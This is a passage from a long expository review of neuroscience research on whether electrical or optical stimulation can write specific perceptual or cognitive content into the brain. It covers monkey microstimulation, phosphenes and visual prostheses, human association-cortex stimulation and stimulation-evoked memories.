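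Recordings alone cannot show which activity pattern would produce a given content. Suppose a red light makes neurons A and B fire equally strongly, but downstream areas respond only to A. A decoder connected to B will detect the red light just as well as one connected to A, yet stimulating B won't make anyone see red. In statistical notation, a decoder relies on P(content | activity), the probability of a content given the observed activity, while a stimulator depends on P(content | do(activity)), where "do" means that the activity was set from outside.

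*Playing the electric light orchestra* mentions neurons in visual cortex that respond consistently to depth cues in pairs of images where one eye's picture is the negative of the other's, although viewers see no coherent depth in them. Recording neurons' responses is therefore not enough to find out whether they contribute to a percept, and experimenters have to interfere with them.

### Pushing a monkey's judgement

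Salzman, Britten and Newsome published the best-known test in 1990. Monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some drifting in one direction and the rest jumping at random, and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. The experimenters had lowered an electrode into MT, an area of visual cortex that responds to motion, and determined which direction the neurons at its tip responded to most strongly. They passed a current of 10 microamperes through the electrode on a random half of the trials.

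When the current was on, the monkeys chose the neurons' preferred direction more often, whether the motion was easy or hard to see. They received a drink only for correctly reporting which way the dots moved, so they had nothing to gain from following the current. At 80 microamperes, the bias disappeared and the monkeys made more mistakes overall. Moving the electrode by about 100 micrometres also removed the bias.

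Such a crude stimulus could work because neurons in each MT column share a preferred direction of motion, so it hardly mattered which of them fired. By the classical current-distance law, a current of 80 microamperes reaches 2.8 times as far as one of 10, probably far enough to activate columns that prefer other directions.

In 1998, Ranulfo Romo's group in Mexico City ran a similar experiment on touch. A probe vibrated against a monkey's fingertip, paused and vibrated again, and the monkey reported which vibration was faster. Many neurons in the primary touch cortex fire in time with such vibrations. The experimenters replaced the second vibration with current pulses at the same frequency, and the monkeys did about as well as before. The current supplied the whole stimulus, whereas Salzman's group had only altered the response to dots on a screen. But the content was a single number, the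 frequency, which the pulses could copy directly, at 20 per second for a vibration of 20 hertz. The task also didn't reveal whether the pulses felt like a vibration.

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) tested object recognition by having monkeys judge whether noisy pictures showed a face. Electrically stimulating parts of the inferotemporal cortex where neurons preferred faces made the monkeys answer "face" more often, and the effect was larger at sites with a stronger preference. Face-preferring neurons cluster together, as neurons that prefer the same direction do in MT, so one electrode can drive many of them. The experiment shows that these neurons contribute to the judgement. But the monkeys chose between two answers about a picture that was already there, so we can't conclude that stimulation made them see a face where there was none, let alone a particular face.

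People can describe what electrical stimulation adds to their perception. In one patient with epilepsy, stimulating a colour-sensitive region produced what the patient called a "blue, purple colour", and the same electrode later recorded its strongest responses to blue-purple pictures.

The activity of other neurons predicted a content, but stimulating them didn't affect judgements of it. Some neurons in MST, an area next to MT, respond to the direction the animal is heading, using signals from both the eyes and the balance organs. Stimulating them shifted judgements of heading based on vision but not those based on balance. Some MT neurons distinguish depths finely enough to explain how well a monkey judges them, but stimulating MT biased only coarse judgements of depth. According to the review, negative results like these are seldom published, so the successes may look more typical than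 they are.

The effect of stimulating neurons also depends on their other preferences. *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT* (2004) tested 102 MT sites in three monkeys that were judging direction. In two of the monkeys, stimulating sites insensitive to depth strongly biased the judgements, while stimulating depth-sensitive sites had little or no effect, even though depth was irrelevant to the task. *Causal contribution of optic flow signal in Macaque extrastriate visual cortex* describes an MST site that preferred both clockwise rotation and rightward motion. Stimulating it biased the monkey towards "clockwise" when it was judging rotation and towards "rightward" when it was judging straight motion. The content the site contributed therefore depended on what the monkey was looking at and trying to decide.

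### Why phosphenes are not pixels

Phosphenes often merge or change position when several electrodes are stimulated together, which makes it hard to build a picture from one phosphene per electrode, as designers of visual implants long assumed they could. Bosking, Oswalt and colleagues (2022), in *Percepts evoked by multi-electrode stimulation of human visual cortex*, tested 313 groups of surface electrodes in 11 sighted people with epilepsy. Two electrodes less than 4 millimetres apart usually produced a single phosphene, and two further apart usually produced two. Three electrodes gave a consistent arrangement, but its position, size and tilt changed from trial to trial. With more than three, people struggled to say what they had seen. No group of electrodes produced a recognisable form.

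Phosphenes merge partly because the current activates overlapping patches of cortex. Bosking's group modelled the activity around each electrode as a bell-shaped hill and added the hills together. The sum of two equal hills with standard deviation σ has a single peak until their centres are more than 2σ apart. If people see one phosphene per peak, a boundary of 4 millimetres between seeing one phosphene and seeing two implies a σ of about 2 millimetres.

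Most neurons in primary visual cortex respond to edges of a particular tilt, so the cortex does not store a picture as a grid of bright and dark points. A letter T activates the neurons that respond to vertical or horizontal edges, but an electrode activates nearby neurons whatever tilt they respond to. A row of phosphenes therefore produces very different activity from a line, even if the phosphenes are perfectly separate and cover the same part of the map.

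In *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, Fine and Boynton (2024) built a model based on the known structure of primary visual cortex. It predicted the location, size, brightness and shape of the percepts people had reported in many earlier studies. Their simulations suggest that, for the foreseeable future, this structure is likely to limit what recipients see. If so, adding electrodes would improve vision less than adding pixels improves a screen.

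### Letters

One way to avoid the merging is to stimulate the electrodes one after another. In *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*, Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) compare this to drawing on someone's palm. A Z is easy to recognise when a single probe traces it on the skin, but it feels like a blob when several probes press the whole shape at once. In one sighted participant, stimulating five surface electrodes together had produced only two large phosphenes. The researchers instead used the electrodes in sequence to trace letters on the visual cortex of blind and sighted people.

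Current steering can fill the gaps between electrodes by splitting current between them. In a blind participant (03-281), one electrode produced a phosphene 13.3 degrees to the right of centre and another produced one at 5.4 degrees. Three different splits of the current between them produced phosphenes at 11.4, 9.8 and 8.0 degrees, probably by moving the centre of a broad patch of activity.

Two blind participants drew the traced shapes without any training. One replied "N as in Nancy" to a pattern meant as an N. The other's implant was so slow that each shape took about ten seconds, and this participant saw separate phosphenes one after another but could still put them together. Beauchamp's group suggests that tracing works because it keeps phosphenes from merging and activates circuits that process motion, which can also convey form.

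Tracing is slow, however, and draws with one phosphene at a time, which makes it hard to show an object that moves or changes shape. The fastest test presented 86 lines per minute, each going up or down, which conveyed about 0.6 bits per second after accounting for errors.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Shape perception via a high-channel-count neuroprosthesis in monkey visual cortex*, showed that simultaneous stimulation can work with penetrating electrodes. They implanted 16 Utah arrays in each of two macaques, for 1,024 electrodes per animal, 896 of them in primary visual cortex. The median current needed to evoke a phosphene was 23 microamperes in one monkey and 50 in the other. Before surgery, the monkeys had learned to identify 16 letters on a screen, including letters made of sparse dots. The researchers then simultaneously stimulated 8, 10 or 15 electrodes whose receptive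 fields formed one of two letters.

| Content | Source | Subjects | Electrodes per shape | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of five traced shapes | Beauchamp and colleagues | 1 blind person | up to 5, surface | 93% | 20% |
| One of four traced letters | Beauchamp and colleagues | 1 blind person | up to 6, surface | 93% | 25% |
| One of four traced letters | Beauchamp and colleagues | 1 sighted person | from a grid of 24, surface | 15 of 23 trials | 25% |
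| One of three traced shapes, 30 a minute | Beauchamp and colleagues | 1 blind person | up to 6, surface | 92% | 33% |
| Line going up or down, 86 a minute | Beauchamp and colleagues | 1 blind person | up to 6, surface | 87% | 50% |
| One of two letters, all points at once | Chen and colleagues | 2 monkeys | 8–15, penetrating | 81% and 71% | 50% |
| Direction of three successive points | Chen and colleagues | 2 monkeys | 3, penetrating | 76% and 69% | 50% |
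| Two points aligned vertically or horizontally | Chen and colleagues | 2 monkeys | 2, penetrating | 70% and 64% | 50% |

The monkeys did better than chance within the first few trials with new sets of electrodes, and they didn't improve over the next 30. When the electrodes formed no letter, the monkeys were still guessing after 100 trials, with 48% and 47% correct. With the letters, then, they evidently hadn't just learned which response went with which sensation, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the phosphenes closely resembled the letters on the screen. But with only two letters to choose from, a monkey could succeed by noticing part of the pattern, such as the points at the bottom right that an L has and a T lacks.

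The researchers also found an objective sign that a phosphene was visible by recording from V4, an area further along the visual pathway. The current at which V4's response reached half its maximum closely matched the current at which the monkey saw the phosphene half the time, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.96. V4 responses could therefore be used to calibrate an implant's hundreds of electrodes without asking the user about each one. But the V4 signal predicted only whether the monkey would notice the phosphene, not what it looked like. In people, phosphenes vary in colour, brightness, shape and apparent distance.

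The Spanish team's work with a blind participant is the closest human counterpart. Electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate percepts, according to *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology*. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) reports that using several electrodes together lowered the current needed at each, and that she could identify letters and the boundaries of objects.

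Each hemisphere has 25 to 30 square centimetres of primary visual cortex, enough for about 160 to 190 separate phosphenes with surface electrodes 4 millimetres apart. A spacing of 0.4 millimetres would allow 16,000 to 19,000 if surgeons could reach the whole area, much of which is inside a deep fold. Simulations cited by Chen's group suggest that a few hundred phosphenes are enough to recognise letters, while reading fluently or recognising objects in a crowded scene may take thousands. But even penetrating electrodes a few tenths of a millimetre apart have sometimes produced a single fused phosphene.

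### Devices for blind people

The best-known company in the field, Elon Musk's Neuralink, is developing an implant called Blindsight that would turn a camera's images into pulses in visual cortex. At the end of September 2026, Kozai wrote that Blindsight had a "breakthrough" designation from the US Food and Drug Administration, which speeds up review but is not approval, and that nobody had received the implant, so there were no results in people. Musk had said in June 2025 that the first implants would come within six to twelve months, according to AI Shift News' *Neuralink Blindsight*. In Loupia (2026), *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, he says that the device is ready and lacks only the regulators' permission. On 3 December he said the first implant would come "soon", according to Delgado (2026), *Neuralink se acerca a uno de los mayores sueños de Elon Musk*.

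A rival wireless implant, the ICVP, is further along. In October 2026, Rush University Medical Center in Chicago announced that surgeons had implanted it in a third blind person. Laws (2026), in *Scientists test brain implant that could help people with total blindness see*, describes the result as "very crude artificial vision", which the developers compare to looking through the holes of a kitchen colander. Recipients still need a cane and cannot read or see faces, but the developers hope they will manage some visually guided tasks.

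### Edges on a fingertip, and columns

In the touch cortex, overlapping sensations can be an advantage. Greenspon, Valle and colleagues (2024) found in *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation* that each electrode produces a sensation with a clear centre and blurred borders. Their three participants had trouble quickly locating the weak sensation from a single electrode. Stimulating several electrodes whose sensations overlapped produced a stronger sensation that was easier to locate, and helped participants use a bionic hand more precisely.

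Valle and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to produce sensations of edges and motion in people with spinal cord injuries. They chose electrodes whose sensations lay along a line on the skin and stimulated them together, and the participants felt an edge. When they stimulated electrodes in sequence, the participants felt something moving across the skin, and the researchers could control its direction and speed. Both are richer content than a touch on one finger. As with the letters, the researchers used a map of positions to arrange simple sensations into a shape, so they did not have to know which neurons normally respond to an edge.

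Anna Wang Roe's group targets those neurons directly. Its summary, *Brain Machine Interface Gets a Map*, argues that spreading current activates many columns at once, producing featureless phosphenes. The researchers first imaged the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats to see which columns responded most to which tilt. Then they laid a bundle of 100 optical fibres on the surface, each 200 micrometres wide, about the width of a column. Pulses of infrared light through a fibre excite the tissue beneath it without genetic modification.

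The researchers used light to stimulate a line of fibres in one hemisphere while the anaesthetised cats' eyes were shown striped patterns. In the other hemisphere, columns tuned to the tilt of that line responded more strongly to the stripes, and columns tuned to other tilts responded less. The light therefore predictably affected a circuit for edges several centimetres of wiring away. But it only adjusted the response to stripes that were already in view, and the cats could not report what they saw.

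### Where the maps give out

All these results depend on neurons with similar preferences lying close together. Higher areas have some such clusters, including the one for faces, but many neurons there respond to combinations of things, a property called mixed selectivity. For example, a neuron in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, might fire for a cup when the task is to remember it and for a key when the task is to ignore it. Stimulating this neuron alone would not convey "cup", "key", "remember" or "ignore", because only the combined activity of many such neurons identifies any one of these.

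Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found mixed selectivity in monkeys that had to remember sequences of pictures. The researchers could still decode an aspect of the task from the population after mathematically removing each neuron's preference for it. Activity also spread over many dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly and over fewer when they made errors. Mixed selectivity helps decoding, because almost any sample of neurons carries some information about everything in the task. It also makes writing harder. A hundred electrodes could be enough if downstream areas respond to only ten combinations of firing rates, but mixed selectivity suggests that the number is much larger in the prefrontal cortex.

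A few neurons each seem to stand for one specific content, such as a particular person. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) recorded from people with epilepsy who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and supports memory. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, but not to other people. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

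Nobody knows whether driving the right concept cells with an electrode would make a person think of Halle Berry. These cells fire about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, later than cells in most visual areas, so they may help store or recall an experience more than they create it. Estimates from such recordings also suggest that a single concept activates a million or more neurons. Neighbouring neurons often respond to unrelated people and places, so a pulse that reached a cell for one concept would also reach cells for others.

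A mapping from patterns to content made for one person would not work for another. Even primary visual cortex, which has the same layout in everyone, is two to three times as large in some people as in others, so a surgeon has to map each implant recipient. What a person's concept cells respond to depends on the people and things that person has encountered. Tang and colleagues (2023) decoded the rough meaning of stories from brain scans, but a decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Individual mapping is feasible for the positions of a hundred phosphenes, but mapping concepts would require presenting each one, which nobody can do for a thought the person has never had.

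The pattern that stands for a given content can also change. Schoonover and colleagues (2021) followed neurons in the smell cortex of mice for weeks. The neurons that responded to the same smells gradually changed, and a classifier trained on the first day's responses was close to chance after 32 days. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. A speech decoder can be retrained on sentences the user has confirmed, but an implant that wrote to individual neurons would have no such sentences to retrain on, and a pattern from last month might now stand for different content or none.

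Drift affects some mappings less than others. In the touch cortex, the place on the hand where people feel each electrode's stimulation has stayed stable for years. Gallego and colleagues (2020) found that the overall patterns of motor cortex activity in reaching monkeys remained similar for up to two years, once recordings from different days were mathematically aligned. If the neural manifold is stable while each neuron's contribution to it changes, an implant could target a position on the manifold and keep updating which neurons produce it, but it would have to record as well as stimulate.

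### Could AI or light supply the missing dictionary?

The number of possible stimuli is the best argument for using AI. A Utah array with 96 electrodes has 61 million possible groups of five. Testing one group every five seconds, nonstop, would take almost ten years, even without varying the current or the order. A model that learned from a few thousand tests and predicted the rest would make the search practical. *Towards biologically plausible phosphene simulation* presents a simulator for this purpose. It is differentiable, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change in each current would alter the simulated picture, and then adjust all the currents together. The result is limited by how accurately the simulator predicts what people see.

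Encoding models predict the activity a given picture would cause, and an implant could use that activity as its target. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used one such model, a neural network, to design images that drove chosen sites in monkeys' V4 beyond the levels natural pictures produced. But the images entered through the eye, so the brain itself turned them into spikes. To produce the same activity with electrodes, an experimenter would also have to know which neurons each current activates, and then test whether the activity causes the percept.

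Granley and colleagues (2025) worked with a blind person who had a 96-electrode array in the visual cortex. They trained a neural network to predict the activity that each stimulus would evoke, then used it to choose stimuli that would produce target patterns of activity at the electrodes. This brought activity closer to the target than conventional methods did, with less current. The recorded activity was also a better predictor of what the participant perceived than the stimulation settings were. AI can thus help with the measurable part of the problem, which is how neurons respond to different currents. However, the participant still saw phosphenes rather than pictures.

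For language and abstract ideas, encoding models are much coarser. Many predict brain scans from the internal activity of a language model. A typical unit of such a scan is a cube 2.6 millimetres on a side, which holds about 280,000 neurons at the density of the human temporal sample. The encoding model predicts whether blood flow in that cube will rise when someone hears a sentence about a bridge, but not which neurons will fire. "The bridge is open" may produce almost the same scan as "the bridge is closed".

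Light can control individual neurons far better than electric current can, but so far mainly in animals. In two-photon optogenetics, researchers genetically modify neurons to respond to light, then aim infrared laser pulses at chosen cells. Hira and Isomura (2026), in *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation*, review experiments on the visual cortex of mice. One team targeted about 50 cells and activated 78% of them, along with some neighbours within 20 micrometres. Another team worked with mice that had learned a visual task. Stimulating two neurons from a group that had formed during learning activated the rest of the group and improved the animals' performance. A third team recorded the activity that a picture evoked and replayed its spatial pattern, which influenced the mice's behaviour much as the picture did. Hira and Isomura imagine a loop in which AI monitors activity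 and chooses the next cells to stimulate. Replay shows that a pattern can cause the right behaviour without anyone understanding the code, but it only works for patterns already recorded in that animal, and a completely blind person has no response to a picture that researchers could record.

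## What do people experience when association cortex is stimulated?

Most evidence about stimulating human association cortex comes from people with epilepsy whose seizures do not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes help them by removing the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they implant 100 to 200 electrodes and record for days until seizures occur. A neurologist also passes current through the electrodes, one neighbouring pair at a time, to identify areas that the surgeon should spare. The patients are awake and describe what they notice.

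*Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation* (Fox, Baek and colleagues, 2020) combined ten years of these sessions at Stanford. Most electrodes were metal discs 2.3 millimetres wide that rested on the cortex, 10 millimetres apart. They delivered 50 pulses per second at 2 to 10 milliamperes. A 0.2-millisecond pulse at 5 milliamperes carries 1 microcoulomb, about 80 times the charge of the common test pulse for penetrating electrodes.

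After each train of pulses, the neurologist, Josef Parvizi, asked an open question such as "Did you notice anything?" If the patient had noticed nothing, Parvizi raised the current, up to the safety limit. In sham trials, he pressed the same buttons and asked the same questions but delivered no current. These trials show how often people report an effect only because they expect one. The researchers left out diseased tissue and any stimulation that set off seizure-like activity.

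### Most sites are silent

The study covered 1,537 sites in 67 patients. The researchers assigned each site to one of seven networks, which are sets of regions whose activity rises and falls together in brain scans of people at rest.

| Network | Main role | Sites | Sites with a reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somatomotor | movement and touch | 291 | 55% |
| Visual | sight | 182 | 52% |
| Salience | noticing what matters at the moment | 210 | 50% |
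| Dorsal attention | directing attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal | planning and control | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | emotion and memory | 195 | 24% |
| Default | remembering, daydreaming | 419 | 21% |

Patients reported an effect in 11 of 116 sham trials (9.5%), and five of those 11 reports came from one person. This false-report rate is nearly half the default network's rate of 21%. But the researchers repeated the stimulation whenever they had time and discarded effects that did not recur. Many of the effects in the higher networks also came from sites near the border with another network, and may have belonged to that network instead. The true rates in the higher networks are therefore probably even lower than the table shows.

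Researchers can also use brain scans to rank the networks along the principal gradient, which runs from areas that handle a single sense or movement to areas that combine many kinds of information. The share of silent sites rose along this gradient, with a correlation of 0.96. That correlation is based on only seven points, and it fell to 0.82 when the researchers divided the cortex into 17 networks. The same trend appeared in an analysis of individual sites.

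The silent sites produced no response even at an average of 6.5 milliamperes, more than the 4.7 that responsive sites needed, so weak current did not explain the lack of response. The default-network sites that did respond needed about as much current as the somatomotor ones. Differences in myelin, the insulation around axons, did not explain the pattern either.

The effects also became less predictable towards the top of the scale. In the visual network, 87% of the effects were visual, and in the somatomotor network 89% were movements or bodily sensations. The higher networks produced fewer but more varied effects, including emotions and memories. Delivering specific content there would be hard because stimulating most sites does nothing, and knowing which network a site belongs to is little help in predicting what stimulating the others will do.

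Fox and colleagues suggest several reasons. Neurons with similar preferences cluster together in sensory areas, but neurons in higher areas tend to have mixed selectivity, so producing a noticeable change may require activating many neurons in many places. Higher areas also have many long-distance connections, which may disperse the effect of the current. The study did not test these explanations against one another.

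The patients may have missed some effects. A vague change is hard to describe, and they could have mistaken a thought caused by the current for their own. The researchers reply that patients often described odd experiences in detail, that a busy hospital room doesn't encourage daydreaming, and that false reports were rare. But sham trials, in which no current is delivered, measure only false reports, so they can't show how often patients missed real effects. Still, stimulation could hardly deliver a message to people through effects they don't notice.

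Researchers can record strong activity in a region where stimulation usually makes people feel nothing. In *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping*, Parvizi, Quabs and colleagues (2026) studied the insula, a region of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. At its front end, 81 of 93 electrodes produced no effect at the settings used, although they delivered at least as much current as those that produced effects elsewhere. But when people had to hold back a mouse click on rare trials, activity rose more at the front end than anywhere else in the insula.

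Fox's patients had no task to do, so the fact that they reported nothing does not rule out effects on performance. *Enhanced Working Memory Binding by Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Parietal Cortex* describes a single patient in whom stimulation improved short-term memory for combinations of features, compared with sham trials.

### Different experiences a few millimetres apart

The networks in Fox's study are large, and sites within one network can differ greatly. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) examines the cingulate cortex and the precuneus, two regions on the inner sides of the hemispheres. The team, which again included Parvizi, analysed 660 sites in 63 people.

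Stimulating about 16% of the sites produced a simple sensation or movement in some part of the body. Another 13% produced complex experiences, such as a feeling of floating in space or a sense of foreboding. About 7% caused dizziness, blurred vision or something hard to classify, and stimulating the rest had no noticeable effect. The share of sites that had an effect varied widely even within the cingulate cortex. In one part towards the front, 71% of sites on the left and 58% on the right did, compared with 9% and 6% in a part at the back.

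Responsive and silent sites often lay side by side. To find out why, the researchers stimulated each site in 28 of the participants with about 40 single pulses and recorded the activity at all the other sites. If a pulse at site A reliably evokes activity at site B, signals can travel from A to B. They then compared responsive sites with silent ones within 5 millimetres in the same person.

The responsive sites had stronger connections with the posterior insula, which processes touch, pain and temperature. Connections with the anterior insula or the side of the frontal lobe made no clear difference by themselves. Sites that caused simple sensations sent stronger signals to the rest of the brain than they received, while the reverse was true of sites that caused complex experiences.

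Connections predicted, on average, whether people would feel something and whether it would be simple or complex, but not which complex experience a person would have. The complex reports were so varied that the researchers left them out of their most detailed comparisons. They focused on the insula partly because many participants had electrodes there, so other connections may matter just as much. They also did not use the connections to forecast responses at new sites, which would be a harder test.

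A surgeon therefore could not rely on a brain atlas to decide where to put an implant's electrodes. Two people with electrodes in the same named region could have entirely different experiences, or one could have none.

### Determination, distorted faces and stray thoughts

Complex experiences are rare, but stimulating the anterior midcingulate cortex gave two people a strong sense of determination. One felt flushing in his chest and compared the feeling to getting ready to drive through a storm, according to Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* (2013). The researchers called it "the will to persevere". HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that the feeling did not occur in sham trials or when the current was applied 5 millimetres away.

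Two people described much the same feeling, so the stimulation site probably determined what kind of feeling it was. But the current did not give them anything in particular to persevere with, and the storm was the man's own comparison.

Stimulating other sites changes how people experience their own bodies. In *Causal evidence for the processing of bodily self in the anterior precuneus* (2023), all nine patients felt a change in their sense of their body or of space when researchers stimulated certain sites in the front part of the precuneus.

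Effects on faces seem more specific. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, stimulated a strip of cortex on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces. Ten patients, five with electrodes on the right side and five on the left, described any change they noticed while looking at people or objects in the room. All five with electrodes on the right saw a face change. One said the neurologist's nose had become saggy and moved to the left, and another said it was almost as if the neurologist were a cat.

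None of the five people with electrodes on the left saw a face change. Four saw sparkles, coloured balls or other lights, and one noticed nothing. If the side made no difference, the chance of all five face reports coming from the group with electrodes on the right would be 1 in 252. The researchers found nearly as many face-selective electrodes on the left (12) as on the right (13). A decoder could therefore have used either side to detect that someone was looking at a face, but only stimulation on the right affected how the face looked. The red-light example may have a real counterpart in people.

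A Bucharest study came closest to putting a thought into someone's head. *Intrusive Thoughts Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation during Stereo-Electroencephalography* (Popa, Donos and colleagues, 2016) reports intrusive thoughts in three of 52 patients after stimulation of the prefrontal cortex or the white matter beneath it. A woman who was listing words said that the word in her mind had disappeared and that "the idea of leaving" had replaced it. A man had a thought that seemed to come from nowhere. In a later trial, he could not remember the thought but felt it might have been embarrassing to say aloud. The third patient felt as if someone were erasing his thoughts and replacing them with something that took up all his attention.

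The researchers had not chosen "the idea of leaving", though it sounds like content from near the top of the ladder. At a lower current, the same electrode had replaced the woman's word with a thought she couldn't remember. At the higher current, her head and eyes also turned to the right, so the idea may have been her way of making sense of an urge to move. The current's most consistent effect in these patients was to interrupt what they were thinking. The woman and the third patient stopped listing words, and the man stopped counting.

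### Does stimulation retrieve memories or construct them?

The Montreal neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield called responses "experiential" when they seemed to bring back a past experience. In the first case, in 1934, he stimulated the upper part of a 14-year-old girl's right temporal lobe, and she cried out that many people were shouting at her for doing something wrong. When asked, she said she could hear her mother and brothers. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) reports about 112 patients in the published literature with apparent memories of this kind.

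Penfield compared the effect to switching on a wire recorder, an early form of tape recorder, and concluded that the brain keeps a permanent record of everything a person has been conscious of. If so, a current might be able to play back a specific piece of stored content. In 1967, the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that something can feel familiar and vivid without being a memory, and that remembering some events does not prove that the brain keeps them all. He thought the patients' scenes were more like dreams, which the brain puts together on the spot.

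Sjöberg develops this objection with research on false memories. Nothing in a mental image marks its source, so people infer the source from how the image feels and from the situation. Someone asked to remember the words "rabbit, watch, truck" may think of "bicycle" and believe it was on the list. In Penfield's patient, the current probably also activated the auditory cortex next to the stimulation site. She may have heard something like voices and taken them for her family's while answering a surgeon's questions.

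He gives four reasons for taking this hypothesis seriously:

1. **The reports are fragments.** Most patients describe a sound or an image and not a whole event. All the reports of remembered music or voices came from sites next to the auditory cortex.
2. **Stimulation causes memory errors.** In a 1982 experiment, Fried and colleagues showed patients faces and lines and later tested whether they recognised them. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe during the test made patients more likely to "recognise" items they had not seen.
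3. **The reports depend on the setting.** Surgeons now often stimulate the cortex of awake patients while removing tumours, but no published case of such a memory has come from these operations in the past half century. Surgeons who are interested in memories may ask about them more and so encourage patients to report them.
4. **The treatment hasn't worked.** In a trial with 42 Alzheimer's patients, stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, produced apparent memories in 20 of them. But it did not lead to any lasting improvement in the group's memory.

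The second reason is the strongest, because the researchers knew the right answers. It shows that a current can make something new seem familiar, but not that every reported scene is false. The fourth is weak, because a genuine memory of a summer long ago would not help anyone learn a list of words. As for the third, tumour operations differ from Penfield's in other ways, and a 2020 review lists nine possible explanations for the discrepancy.

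Some reports also contain a lot of personal detail. Lai, Langevin and colleagues (2020), in *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation*, placed electrodes in the amygdala and hippocampus of two veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder. These structures lie deep in the temporal lobe and are not association cortex. Neither man had epilepsy, so it cannot explain what they experienced. During stimulation, one of them found himself at the gate of his elementary school and later floating beside an oak tree at a house where he used to live. He said he had not thought of the place in about 30 years.

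At other settings, the same man saw scenes he did not recognise. In one, a woman showed him her ceramics, including a kettle made to look like the Earth. He knew throughout that he was in the hospital and could talk about what he saw. His case suggests that both sides may be partly right, and that stimulation can set off a process that mixes real memories with invented material, as dreaming does.

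In the trial with Alzheimer's patients, patients sometimes described a memory in more detail when the current was stronger. At 7 volts, one patient remembered helping a man look for something on his property, and at 10 volts he added that it had been at night, around Halloween. The stronger stimulation could have retrieved more of the memory, or the patient could have filled in details as the questions continued. Nobody has been able to check such reports against a record of what happened. Researchers could do this by filming some of a patient's days before the operation and comparing the films with any scenes that stimulation later evokes.

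### How much does the experimenter choose?

Whether the scenes are retrieved or constructed, their content comes from the patient. Penfield did not choose for the girl to hear her brothers, and he knew of no setting that would have made her hear a stranger reading the news. The faces that changed were already in view. The veteran with the oak tree saw the scene move from a park to an aqueduct to his school, which he compared to changing a channel. The electrode and voltage stayed the same throughout, so the stimulus cannot have specified which scene he saw.

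The current therefore seems to trigger or disturb something the network already contains or is already doing. This conclusion is tentative because the complex cases are few, and most come from patients lying in bed with nothing particular to do. Researchers may also be more inclined to publish a striking experience than a dull one.

Experimenters have some control over the effect, because they can choose the site, and stimulating the same site again often produces the same effect. After mapping a patient, a neurologist could pick an electrode that causes fear or one that causes a feeling of floating, and the patient could tell which it was. By the practical test, this counts as writing. But the neurologist can send only the messages that the available sites happen to produce. Fox's team sorted all its patients' effects into eight categories. With one reliable site for each category, a neurologist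 could send one of eight messages, or 3 bits, per stimulation, plus any finer distinctions within a category.

Searching for more sites might turn up an electrode that reminds a person of their old school, but it would not help to tell them something new, such as a proof they have never learned, because their synapses do not yet store it.

### Would finer stimulation do better?

Proponents of high-density implants can object that these experiments are too crude to show what association cortex can receive. Each disc in Fox's study had about 2,000 times the area of a typical microelectrode contact, and a pulse directly affected an estimated 500,000 cells. If neighbouring neurons represent unrelated things, activating all of them at once might produce nothing coherent, even if activating the right few hundred would produce a clear thought.

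Lyu's results partly support this objection. If sites 5 millimetres apart can differ completely, there may also be differences too fine for a disc 2.3 millimetres wide to stimulate separately. So although people reported no effect when the default network was stimulated, a different pattern of stimulation might still produce one.

But the objection doesn't show that smaller currents would work. If a noticeable change requires many neurons in many places, as Fox and colleagues suspect, a few microamperes at one point would do even less than a few milliamperes. Popa's patient had an intrusive thought at only 0.25 milliamperes, but this isn't strong evidence for weak stimulation, because each pulse lasted a millisecond and so carried 250 nanocoulombs, about 20 times the charge of the common test pulse for microelectrodes. The electrode was also in white matter, where a current can reach axons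 that connect distant areas.

Direct tests with microelectrodes have mostly been in sensory cortex. In the human experiments that *Playing the electric light orchestra* surveyed in 2015, microelectrodes in visual cortex had produced only simple phosphenes, and all the complex forms had come from surface electrodes. *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (Titiz, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment outside the sensory areas. The researchers used wires 100 micrometres thick to stimulate a region that connects the cortex with the hippocampus while 13 patients studied portraits. Stimulation on the right side helped the patients later tell the portraits from similar ones. Small currents can thus affect how well people learn faces, but the faces in this experiment came from photographs, not from the stimulation.

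A test of the objection would need to use a pattern that represents something specific. Researchers could record from a few hundred microelectrodes while a person thinks of a cup on some trials and a key on others, then replay one of the two patterns without saying which and ask the person which object it represents. Such an experiment is plausible because some people with paralysis already have electrode arrays in the parietal cortex for reading their intentions. If the person couldn't identify the object, though, the result would be hard to interpret because the electrodes would reproduce the recorded activity only roughly.

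There is some evidence from monkeys that weak stimulation beyond the first visual area has an effect. According to the 2015 survey, monkeys notice microstimulation in primary visual cortex without special training. Further along the visual pathway, they seem to need extensive training to detect it, but they can learn to do so.

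## Can the brain learn to interpret arbitrary stimulation?

In most attempts to write content into cortex, experimenters look for stimulation that resembles natural activity closely enough for the rest of the brain to respond as usual. Alternatively, they can pick any stimulus the animal can detect, always use it to mean the same thing, and wait for the animal to learn the meaning.

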